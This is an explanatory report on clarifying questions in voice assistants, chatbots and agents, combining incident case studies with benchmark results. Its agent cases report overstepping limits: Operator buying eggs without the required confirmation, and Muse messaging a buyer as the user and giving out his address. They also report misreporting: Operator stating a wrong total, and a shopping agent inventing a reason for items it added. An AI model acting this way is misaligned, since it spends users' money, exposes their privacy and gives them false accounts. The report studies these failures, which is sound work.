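The speakers correctly recognized the wake word and the question in the Whopper advertisement, but did not detect that nobody in the room had asked it. Viewers could have confirmed this if asked, but a clarifying question would have repeated the harm, which was a speaker talking uninvited in someone's living room. A useful check would not involve the user. Schönherr and colleagues report that Amazon keeps a library of audio fingerprints from advertisements and tells devices to stop when many of them send in the same sound at once. They found that the fingerprints sometimes matched the wrong advertisement,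 and warn that Amazon could use the matches to build profiles of what people watch.

### The penny challenge

In December 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. The speaker read out a suggestion from the web to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a charger plugged halfway into a wall socket. Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* recounts that her mother, Kristin Livdahl, shouted "No, Alexa, no!" Amazon apologised and updated Alexa. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) reported that the suggestion apparently came from an article warning people about such challenges.

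The girl's request was underspecified. She had been doing exercises set by a physical education teacher on YouTube and wanted another, but "a challenge" could also mean a quiz. Alexa could have asked what sort of challenge she wanted and who it was for, and she was there to answer. But if she had asked for "something physical I can do indoors", the penny challenge would still have fit. An answer that revealed her age might have led to a safer choice, but the suggestion was just as dangerous for an adult. The main failure was that the search returned the dangerous instruction without the warning, and a better question would not reliably have fixed that.

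### Purchase codes and voice profiles

The dollhouse family could have turned off voice purchasing or required a four-digit spoken code, as Fortune (2017) explained that month. But voice purchasing was on by default, and the code was optional.

A spoken four-digit code is a stronger check than a spoken "yes". People often say "yes" and "right" in conversation, but they are unlikely to say the correct four digits by chance, and a child has to know the code to use it. Children can still learn the code by hearing their parents say it.

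Amazon has since added an option to restrict ordering to voices the system recognises, a second protection that addresses the problem Cobb described. *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to set it up. The restriction does not cover digital purchases, including Kindle books, videos and Alexa skills (add-on apps for the assistant). Using both protections can also weaken the code. According to iDownloadBlog, once someone has given the code, Alexa by default stops asking for it when it recognises that person's voice.

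These settings apply to purchases and don't stop a speaker from waking by mistake. Schönherr and colleagues note that voice profiles don't affect whether a smart speaker activates, because visitors are supposed to be able to use it too. A similar voice or a recording can also fool voice profiles. According to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*, saying "Order" followed by an item now adds it to the shopping cart, and the user then follows prompts to complete the purchase. This gives the household more chance to notice an unintended order, and the user can still cancel it by voice.

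### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in March 2025. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Daniel Wroclawski found it far better at understanding his five-year-old, whose pauses and repeated words had confused the old version. It also responds to indirect remarks, and turned on the extractor fan when he said the bathroom was damp.

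Both improvements remove an accidental safeguard. The old Alexa often couldn't understand a child's rambling request, so it didn't act on it. An assistant that can treat a remark about damp as an instruction could also mistake more of the conversation it overhears for instructions. No study comparable to those from 2020 has measured how often this happens.

Assistants with better understanding still make plain errors. When Wroclawski ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got both his home address and the destination wrong, yet gave the correct home address when he asked for it. It had the information but didn't use it, so nothing was missing for it to ask about, but reading both addresses back to him would have exposed the mistake.

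Two incidents in the home of journalist Amanda Caswell show that recognising speakers remains a problem. In Tom's Guide's *My kids bought 'Extreme Fart Extension' for Alexa+*, she describes hearing Alexa+ announce an order that her young children had placed by voice on Black Friday. Sound effects then played on every Alexa device in the house. Caswell recommends turning off voice purchasing or setting a code. Restricting orders to recognised voices might not have helped, because the extension appears to be a skill, and Amazon's restriction doesn't cover skills.

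The other incident, in Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*, involved no purchase. Caswell's 10-year-old said "Show recent orders", and Alexa+ displayed and read out the presents she had bought for him. This case meets all three parts of the causal test. Caswell knew the list was a secret, and she was in the room to answer a question. The system could also have had a sign that it should ask, since a child was requesting an adult's order history a few weeks before his birthday. Asking Caswell, rather than her son, "Is it all right to read these out?" would have been enough. A voice profile, which she suggests setting up, might have made that possible.

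Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) reported Amazon's figure that customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa, but the figure doesn't show how many of those purchases were mistakes. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Buy" followed by an item and "now" as a phrase customers can use, but doesn't explain whether Alexa+ then asks for confirmation or what it does when it doesn't recognise the voice. The shopping assistant can also buy an item automatically when its price falls to a target the user has set, according to ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products*. Because the user gives that instruction well before the purchase, a final confirmation request would have to reach them wherever they are at the time.

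## Chatbots and agents that went ahead without asking

Chatbots and most agents receive instructions as text or through an app, so mishearing is rarely the problem. They can still guess wrongly why the user wants to know something, how far an instruction goes, or whether the user will be home when a buyer comes. Four cases made public in 2025 and 2026 involve a man who seasoned his food with a toxic salt, a grocery order nobody approved, a stranger who came to collect a keyboard, and 72 eggs that were not on a shopping list.

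### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was well known in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. US regulators ended that use between 1975 and 1989, and awareness of the danger has faded.

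The man spent three weeks in hospital and recovered. As he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harm table salt, or sodium chloride, can do. All the advice he found was about cutting down on sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride instead. He had studied nutrition at college and saw this as a personal experiment. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The doctors think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

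The doctors never saw the conversation, but judging by the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. ChatGPT mentioned that context matters but gave no specific health warning, and it did not ask why they wanted to know, as the doctors presume a medical professional would have.

The user's question could reasonably be about making a cleaning product or about cooking, and bromide is dangerous to eat. ChatGPT acknowledged that the use mattered but left the user to work out how. The user could have answered "What do you want to use it for?" in a few seconds. Under the ask-or-act rule, even a remote chance that the user means to eat the substance justifies that question. If answering it counts as a loss of 1 and bromide poisoning as a loss of 50,000, the system should ask whenever more than one such user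 in 50,000 has food in mind.

A warning such as "Bromide is poisonous if you eat it" would have been even easier than a question, because it is useful for both cleaning and cooking and the user doesn't have to reply. Participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study did much the same when they offered a short list of drinks. The bromide case is therefore as much a failure to warn as a failure to ask.

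Whether a clarifying question would have helped depends on what the man typed, and nobody has recovered his wording. If he told ChatGPT that he wanted to change his diet, his request was clear, and any suggestion of bromide was a dangerous error. If he didn't, a general question might not have been enough. When he arrived at the hospital, he reported taking no medications or supplements, perhaps because he thought of the bromide as salt. The doctors' own test can't settle what happened because, as they point out, each ChatGPT response is unique and builds on what the user typed earlier. OpenAI has also since replaced both versions.

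When the case first appeared in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's safety teams were trying to make its services less risky and to teach its products to recommend professional help, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Such a recommendation helps only if the system recognises that the question concerns someone's health. A person who asks what can replace chloride may seem to be asking about chemistry, and the system can find out by asking what the replacement is for.

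### Operator and the dozen eggs

In February 2025, OpenAI was offering a preview of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, to subscribers of its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recounts asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave his address and logged in to his grocery delivery accounts without realizing that Operator could now use the credit cards saved there.

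Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. It told Fowler about the order only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68.

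Fowler asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them. Someone eager to help might have taken the address, the logins and the words "I can have delivered" as a sign that he wanted eggs at his door. But OpenAI's own rule required Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, and the company gave purchases as an example, so Operator should have asked however it interpreted his request.

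OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests the eggs were not the only case. It also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user. Stricter confirmation would have stopped this order however Operator interpreted the request, while better detection would have helped only if Operator had recognized the request as ambiguous.

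Operator often stopped during other tasks. When Fowler asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan, it halted after 30 seconds because it needed his login, then had him type in the password himself. He counted this constant pausing among its biggest limitations. On Instacart, Fowler had already logged in and saved a card, so Operator could go straight through the checkout. Older flight-booking systems stopped at an empty slot because, like Operator at the login page, they couldn't continue without the missing information. At the Instacart checkout, Operator had all the information it needed but not Fowler's agreement to the purchase.

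A confirmation request can also mislead the user if its details are wrong. In the internet task, Operator missed a minus sign and reported a plan at $13 a month, when the website was offering one for $13 less than the $68 Fowler was paying. Fowler spotted the error by looking at the browser window himself. If Operator had asked him to approve the eggs at its own total of $19.68, he would have seen a price $11.75 too low. He would presumably still have refused, but a customer who did want eggs could have agreed to the wrong price.

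The $31.43 is a small loss, whoever should pay for such an order. Fowler was more worried about what would happen once an agent had access to his work email, thermostat or car.

### The keyboard buyer

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Meta had launched Muse that month to act for people across their apps. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline from a screenshot of Muse's own report to Robb. A buyer for his keyboard reached his building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name and offered to arrange another day.

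Robb said that Muse had also agreed to a "lowball price" and given out his address, and that he learned of all this late that night. He told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. He and the buyer later made amends, according to the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The rating and the wasted trip were minor harms, but nobody can undo the buyer's learning where Robb lives. Robb's building has security, and he said the outcome could have been far worse for someone more vulnerable.

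A dispute soon arose over whether Robb had authorised the pickup. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, contacted Robb to investigate and said that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that Singleton's statement did not establish what had happened in this case, and that Robb's account and screenshots could not show that Muse had overstepped a permission.

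Reports published three weeks later clarified the facts. Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He told Grantham-Philips that he had still expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that he reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. EconoTimes also cites a Guardian report, based on messages from the exchange, that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, which fits the times Muse gave.

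Meta and Robb can both be right, because Muse's controls sorted actions by the tool it used, while Robb was thinking about what those actions might lead to. SiliconANGLE describes software, outside the agent's control, that checks each action Muse tries to take against the user's existing policies and asks the user only if no policy allows it. Once Robb had chosen "always allow" for Marketplace messages, the policy that let Muse say the keyboard was still available also let it tell a stranger where to come. Meta describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but Muse arranged the visit through Marketplace messages.

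Even if Meta is right that Muse had permission for every message, that permission didn't tell it whether Robb would be at home, and it should have asked instead of guessing. It needed to know before it arranged the pickup, and again at 9:27 when the buyer was waiting outside. It could have asked, "Someone wants to collect the keyboard tonight. Will you be in?" Robb would then have learned of the plan in time to refuse it, and the buyer could have waited for an answer, since the sale of a used keyboard wasn't urgent.

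Muse made a different kind of error with a second item. It seems to have suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Robb had already given Muse that minimum, so Muse had nothing to ask him. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press without further comment.

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, also disagreed with Meta about what he had allowed Muse to do. He reported that it had watched the notifications on his Mac, including messages, although he had never given it that access. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that users must switch on two separate settings first. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls on agents' access to apps, saying that such access could happen without users' "full knowledge and understanding". A standing permission can save a user dozens of confirmation requests, but the user has to understand what it covers when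 granting it.

AI laboratories have had trouble with agents that go further than intended. By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed unexpected behaviour by their own agents (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes a company that wants an approved invoice processed, and a subscription renewal comes up during the work. An employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone with authority. Conventional software stops because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may infer that the renewal supports the task and try to pay it. Similarly, Operator bought eggs when its task was to find them, and Muse invited a buyer over when its task was to answer buyers.

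### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire received four 18-egg cartons that he hadn't wanted. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the incident from a screenshot Smith posted. He had given his AI agent a photo of his shopping list, the agent had filled an online cart, and Smith had checked out. When he demanded an explanation, the agent said it could find no note of why it had chosen four cartons, then suggested it had misread the line for eggs. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent concluded that it had added the eggs "without any reason". The article doesn't name the agent's maker or report a company response.

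The list was unambiguous and had all the information the agent needed to see that Smith hadn't asked for eggs. If the agent thought eggs were on the list, it had no more reason to ask about them than about any other item. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of an appointment entered for the wrong time, the system likewise had a complete instruction but a false belief about its contents.

Smith's case is different because he approved the order himself, paying for the cart without noticing the four cartons of eggs in it. A cart shows everything the agent has chosen but doesn't mark which items weren't on the list, so the shopper has to compare the two from memory. The agent could have checked its cart against the photo and told Smith that the eggs were an addition. That would have caught an item added for no reason, but if the agent had misread the photo, a second reading might have repeated the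 mistake.

The quantity could also have prompted a check, since seventy-two eggs is a lot for most households. A human shopper might have phoned because of the number alone. A shop or an agent's developer could write a rule that flags unusual quantities, and it would work no matter how sure the agent was about the list.

### Applying the causal test

The three middle columns of this table are the three parts of the causal test.

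| Case | Who had the fact? | Was there a sign? | Would an answer have come in time? | Was the failure to ask a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | The man knew he meant to eat it | Probably, unless he had already mentioned his diet | Yes, he was in the conversation | Probably, though a warning would have worked too |
| Operator | Fowler knew he wanted only a price | Yes, buying went beyond "find", and OpenAI required a confirmation request | Yes, Operator could have waited indefinitely | Yes |
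| Muse | Robb knew he would be out | Yes, a pickup needs somebody at home | Probably, since the sale wasn't urgent | Yes, even if his setting allowed the messages |
| Seventy-two eggs | Smith knew he hadn't listed eggs | Not in the list, though the quantity was odd | Yes, but he had already missed the eggs at checkout | Mostly no, the agent had added an item to a complete list |

The conclusion about the bromide case is the least certain, because it depends on the wording of a conversation that only the man and OpenAI had access to. The conclusion about Operator is the firmest, because OpenAI accepted that a required check was missing. Fowler also saw the alert on his phone within minutes, so he could evidently have seen a question there too.

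### The limits of incident reports as evidence

These cases prove that such failures happen in products people use, and they show which check was missing, but not how common the failures are. Nobody has published the number of purchases Operator made correctly or the number of pickups Muse arranged without trouble. OpenAI's word "occasionally" is the closest thing to a rate in any of the four cases.

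The number of stories is also a poor guide, because it depends on how often people go public. Suppose an agent receives a million unclear requests and guesses wrongly on 5% of them, and 1% of the wrong guesses do real harm. If 1% of the 500 people harmed tell the press, there will be five stories. An agent that guessed wrongly on 1% of the requests would harm 100 people, but it would also produce five stories if 5% of them came forward. A reader who counted stories would think the two agents equally careless.

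Harmless guesses rarely become news. If Robb had been at home and happy with the price, he would have sold his keyboard and perhaps recommended Muse to his followers. A shopper who gets the wrong brand of eggs probably eats them. Agents that ask too often get even less attention. Fowler thought Operator's constant pausing was one of its biggest limitations, but his headline was about the $31 eggs. Incident reports therefore make guessing look worse than it is and provide little evidence of how much asking users would tolerate.

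The people in these stories were also unusual users. Fowler was testing Operator for a column. Robb, who reviews consumer technology, said he went into the experiment "like a guinea pig". Smith posted his eggs on X, and the bromide case became public because doctors wrote it up for a medical journal. People are less likely to publicise minor mistakes, such as an agent sending a relative an awkward message. Testers may also give an agent wider access than a cautious user would, or watch it more closely.

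Collections of incidents have the same weaknesses. The AI Incident Database's entry on Operator's eggs, *Incident 1028*, relies only on Fowler's column. The database groups similar later events under the first one as "variants", so the number of entries isn't the number of events. The five reports in its bromide entry all concern one patient. An automatic classifier filed the egg purchase under "Lack of capability or robustness", a category that would also fit many errors that asking a question couldn't have prevented. Counting failures to ask would require reading the reports and applying something like the causal test to each.

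The doctors' report and Live Science describe the doctors' test of ChatGPT differently, and the difference affects whether the error counts as a failure to ask a clarifying question. According to the report, the doctors asked what could replace chloride. That question leaves the purpose open, so a good answer might begin by asking about it. Live Science says they asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet. That question gives the purpose, so an answer that recommends bromide is simply wrong.

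An agent's own account of its mistake is weak evidence too. Smith's agent blamed a nonexistent line on the list, then dropped the explanation when he objected. Operator got the total of its purchase wrong. Muse's times for the evening seem accurate, but mainly because they match the Guardian's account of the messages. Logs are usually the best records, but the company that made the system often controls access to them. Robb learned how far his permission extended only after he reviewed the activity with Meta.

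These reports also have no comparison case. Nobody can rerun Robb's evening with an agent that asks, or find out whether the man with the bromide would have believed a warning. Experimenters can make that comparison with a test request, because they choose which fact to leave out and can give a system the same request many times.

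## Tests of whether chatbots ask about unclear questions

Most controlled tests of whether chatbots ask for clarification use questions with several right answers. A judge, usually another language model, labels each of the chatbot's replies as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Experimenters often add clear questions to see whether the chatbot also asks for clarification when it doesn't need to.

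Many of the questions in these tests come from AmbigQA, a dataset by Min, Michael and colleagues (2020). They took questions from real Google searches, found that more than half had several plausible answers, and rewrote each ambiguous question as a set of specific ones. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the question is about the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. CLAMBER (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sorted ambiguity into types and tested whether models could recognise it and write a suitable clarifying question.

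### Noticing an ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Six models came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, all from 2025 or earlier. In one task, the models answered the questions, and GPT-5 nano labeled each reply as a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer. A reply could be labeled as both an answer and a question. In the other task, the prompt explained what makes a question ambiguous and told the model to classify each question as ambiguous or not.

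When told to look for ambiguity, eight of the ten models found it in roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When simply answering, no model asked for clarification on more than 5% of them, and seven did so on fewer than 1%. The table gives the figures for six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions when answering |
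|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The results for clear questions weaken the claim that the models know. Qwen2.5-14B labeled clear questions as ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its 70% rate is weak evidence that it noticed the ambiguity. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two to some extent, with a gap of about 24 points, but they still almost never asked for clarification.

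The low asking rates are partly due to the test's design. The first task told models to answer the question directly, which gave models that follow instructions little reason to ask. The judge also made mistakes. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, so it should have labeled at least 99% of the replies as answers only, but it gave that label to 92%. Even if all the other replies contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked about only 8% of the ambiguous questions.

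Su and Cardie repeated both tasks with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. On ambiguous questions, average accuracy rose from 46% to 55%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's asking rate halved to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages did not reliably help models recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80% without the passages. Su and Cardie suspect that the passages lead models to treat the question as answerable. If so, a chatbot that searches the web before replying may ask fewer clarifying questions than one that doesn't.

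### Newer models and answers that cover several meanings

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on AmbigQA questions. A simulated user was assigned one meaning of each question and revealed it only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Without instructions about ambiguity, both models usually answered straight away, and they made between 0.8 and 0.9 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation but lengthened the average conversation from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The model also asked 1.8 questions per conversation about things it had already asked about or the user had already settled.

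Neither test gives credit for a reply that covers several meanings at once. Su and Cardie's judge would label a reply as a plain answer even if it named all three actresses who played Annie, and Dutta and colleagues treat such a reply as a series of guesses. It may still be the best reply to a short factual question, because the user can pick out the right name without another exchange. A low asking rate therefore overstates the harm if many of the answers covered several meanings.

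In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) score chatbots' replies to unclear questions about Indian mutual funds. Investors can buy these funds directly or, at a higher fee, through a distributor. Over three years, the direct version of one fund returned 14.72% a year and the distributor version 13.97%. Someone who asks for "the" return might hold either version. If the assistant doesn't know which, Yadav and colleagues want it to give both figures, labelled, and to ask only when it has no basis for an answer.

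In one test, eleven models available in October 2026 answered unclear questions, with the figures for both readings provided. Some questions left open whether the investor had paid in a lump sum or monthly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol coded the replies, and a reply counted only if both coded it the same way. This was a conflict of interest, because they were also among the models tested. Both models pointed out the ambiguity in every one of their replies that counted. Across all the models, 149 of 713 replies picked one reading without saying so, and five models produced 140 of them.

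The models did much worse in another of the study's tests, where the data contained only one reading. A lookup tool returned a single figure with a vague label, and it was not the figure the user wanted. When asked for the net inflow into equity funds, GPT-4.1 received a number labelled "growth", which was the change in the funds' total assets, and reported it as the inflow. The true inflow was about a third as large. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 in this condition, and they asked the user a question in only 1 of the 162 replies they based on vaguely labelled data. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126, and in most of the other cases it pointed out the gap or asked the user a question.

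A prompt can make a model ask about such data, but it may then ask too much. Yadav and colleagues told a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare what the question asked for with what each field measured. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, its questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. It also asked in 21 of 53 cases where the data was fully labeled and no question was needed. They calculated that always asking works better than using this prompt if a needless question is less than half as bad as a wrong answer.

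### Conversations with more than one turn

A single exchange can't show whether a model uses the reply to its question or knows when to stop. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each as a conversation with six kinds of simulated user:

- a precise user, who supplies the missing fact
- a vague user, who supplies part of it
- an off-topic user, who talks about something else
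- a contradictory user, who gives inconsistent replies
- a mistaken user, who states something false
- a user who refuses to say more

The model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and should generally ask again after the other four kinds of reply. Luo and colleagues measured how often ten models chose correctly between answering and asking. GPT-4.1 scored 78% on the first turn, 57% on the second and 56% on the third, while the small Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87% to 51% to 21%. They conclude that models increasingly answer too early as a conversation goes on.

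The scores by turn seem to overstate this fall, because they appear to count a choice as right only if the model's earlier choices were right too, so any mistake also lowers the scores for later turns. The model o3 scored 71.8% on the first turn and averaged 64.2% across the six users on the second. Multiplying the two gives 46.1%, which matches its published second-turn score, and the same calculation comes within a percentage point of the published scores for the other nine models.

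Dividing out earlier mistakes gives a rough rate for each turn. With the four users whose replies left the matter open, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification about 78% of the time on the first turn, 81% on the second and 89% on the third, so it didn't ask less often in later turns. Qwen-2.5-7B asked 87%, 45% and 54% of the time, so it did ask less often after the first turn.

Several models also made the opposite mistake of asking too many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question in 63% of cases after the precise user had supplied the missing fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking in 85% of cases after a user had refused to say more.

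*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole conversation. A model earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant and loses a little for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes and for unhelpful questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the meaning in 84% of conversations after an average of 1.4 questions. K2-V2, which almost never asked, did so in 39%. K2-Think V2 averaged about four questions per conversation but identified the meaning in only 74%, so asking more questions did not make up for asking poor ones.

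This scoring resembles the ask-or-act rule, except that it treats every mistake as equally serious. A model would lose the same point for naming the wrong actress as for giving the wrong dose of a drug, so the test can't measure whether models ask more readily when a mistake would be serious. AmbigQA has the same limitation. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that some high-stakes uses may call for extra questions that their scoring penalises.

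A clarifying question is useful only if it leads to a better answer. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company accounts, each with at least two correct readings. Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its family of apps. The models could ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 asked questions in 98.8% of cases but gave the intended figure in only 20.2%. When the prompt stated the intended reading, it was right in 95.4%.

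The high asking rate shows how much the set-up matters, since models that seldom ask in an ordinary chat may ask nearly every time when a test lists asking among the permitted actions. The low accuracy is harder to interpret, because people who took 50 of the questions in the same format got only 30% right. Yes-or-no questions are a slow way to find out which of several figures someone wants. In a trial of newer models, also with 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 got 44% right and GPT-5.6 got 30%.

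### Medical conversations

In medicine, a missing fact can change the right advice, and patients often don't know which facts matter. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for judging the reply to each one, and seeking missing context is one of the test's seven themes. A reply to "My chest hurts" can therefore earn points both for asking how long the pain has lasted and for giving useful advice. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but that their handling of emergencies and missing context remained unreliable.

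*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into consultations. The model saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while a simulated patient had the rest of the record. One patient is a 40-year-old woman who sleeps badly, has little appetite and feels tired. Only the full record mentions that she has become hopeless, has lost weight and drinks wine instead of eating. These details make depression much more likely than simple insomnia.

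Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never asked for missing details unless the prompt gave them the option. Prompting them to ask lowered accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering from the same incomplete information. Accuracy improved by 22.3% when the system made the model explain and rate its confidence several times before deciding whether to ask. It was still 10.3% lower than when the models saw the whole record at the start. These models are now old, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a model can ask and still fail to benefit.

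Simulated patients answer whatever a model asks, in full sentences and from a complete record. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested real people instead, giving 1,298 members of the public written descriptions of a medical problem and asking them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

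When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than participants without them. Much of that gap therefore came from what people typed, what the models replied and how people understood the replies. The trial didn't compare a chatbot that asked more questions with one that asked fewer, so it can't show how much better questions would narrow the gap.

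*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a medical system designed to ask questions, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system could then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis, and another model with the full case file revealed only what the system requested. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check for errors. The panel commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold.

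The updated study, published in *Science* in October 2026, found that MAI-DxO was correct on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 was right on 78.6% of cases with only a short prompt telling it to ask questions and order tests. With the MAI-DxO panel, o3 scored 79.9%, and its tests and consultations cost $2,397 per case instead of $7,850. Most of the accuracy therefore came from prompting o3 to gather information, and the panel mainly made it more selective. Asking was also easier in the study than it is with the public. The model holding the case file answered in clinical language and never forgot a symptom. It refused requests that were too vague, which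 showed the system that it needed to be more specific.

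## Tests of whether agents ask during a task

Unlike a chatbot, which has the whole question in front of it when it replies, an agent often discovers what a request leaves out only after it has started work. For example, an agent asked to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database may find out that nobody has defined "quick" only when it opens the tables. A wrong guess also does more damage, because the agent's later steps build on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters rather than calendar quarters.

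Researchers test how agents handle missing information by removing details from the instructions for tasks with checkable results, mostly in programming and database work. They usually let the agent question a simulated user who knows those details.

### Allowing, encouraging and requiring questions

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each. Six models then tried to fix the software in three conditions: with the full report, with the shortened report, and with the shortened report plus a simulated user who had read the full one. The software's own tests checked each fix.

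Asking raised the number of problems solved by up to 74% over working from the shortened report alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. These gains show how much the answers helped, but not whether the models knew when to ask. The prompt in the third condition required them to ask, because they otherwise worked without asking any questions.

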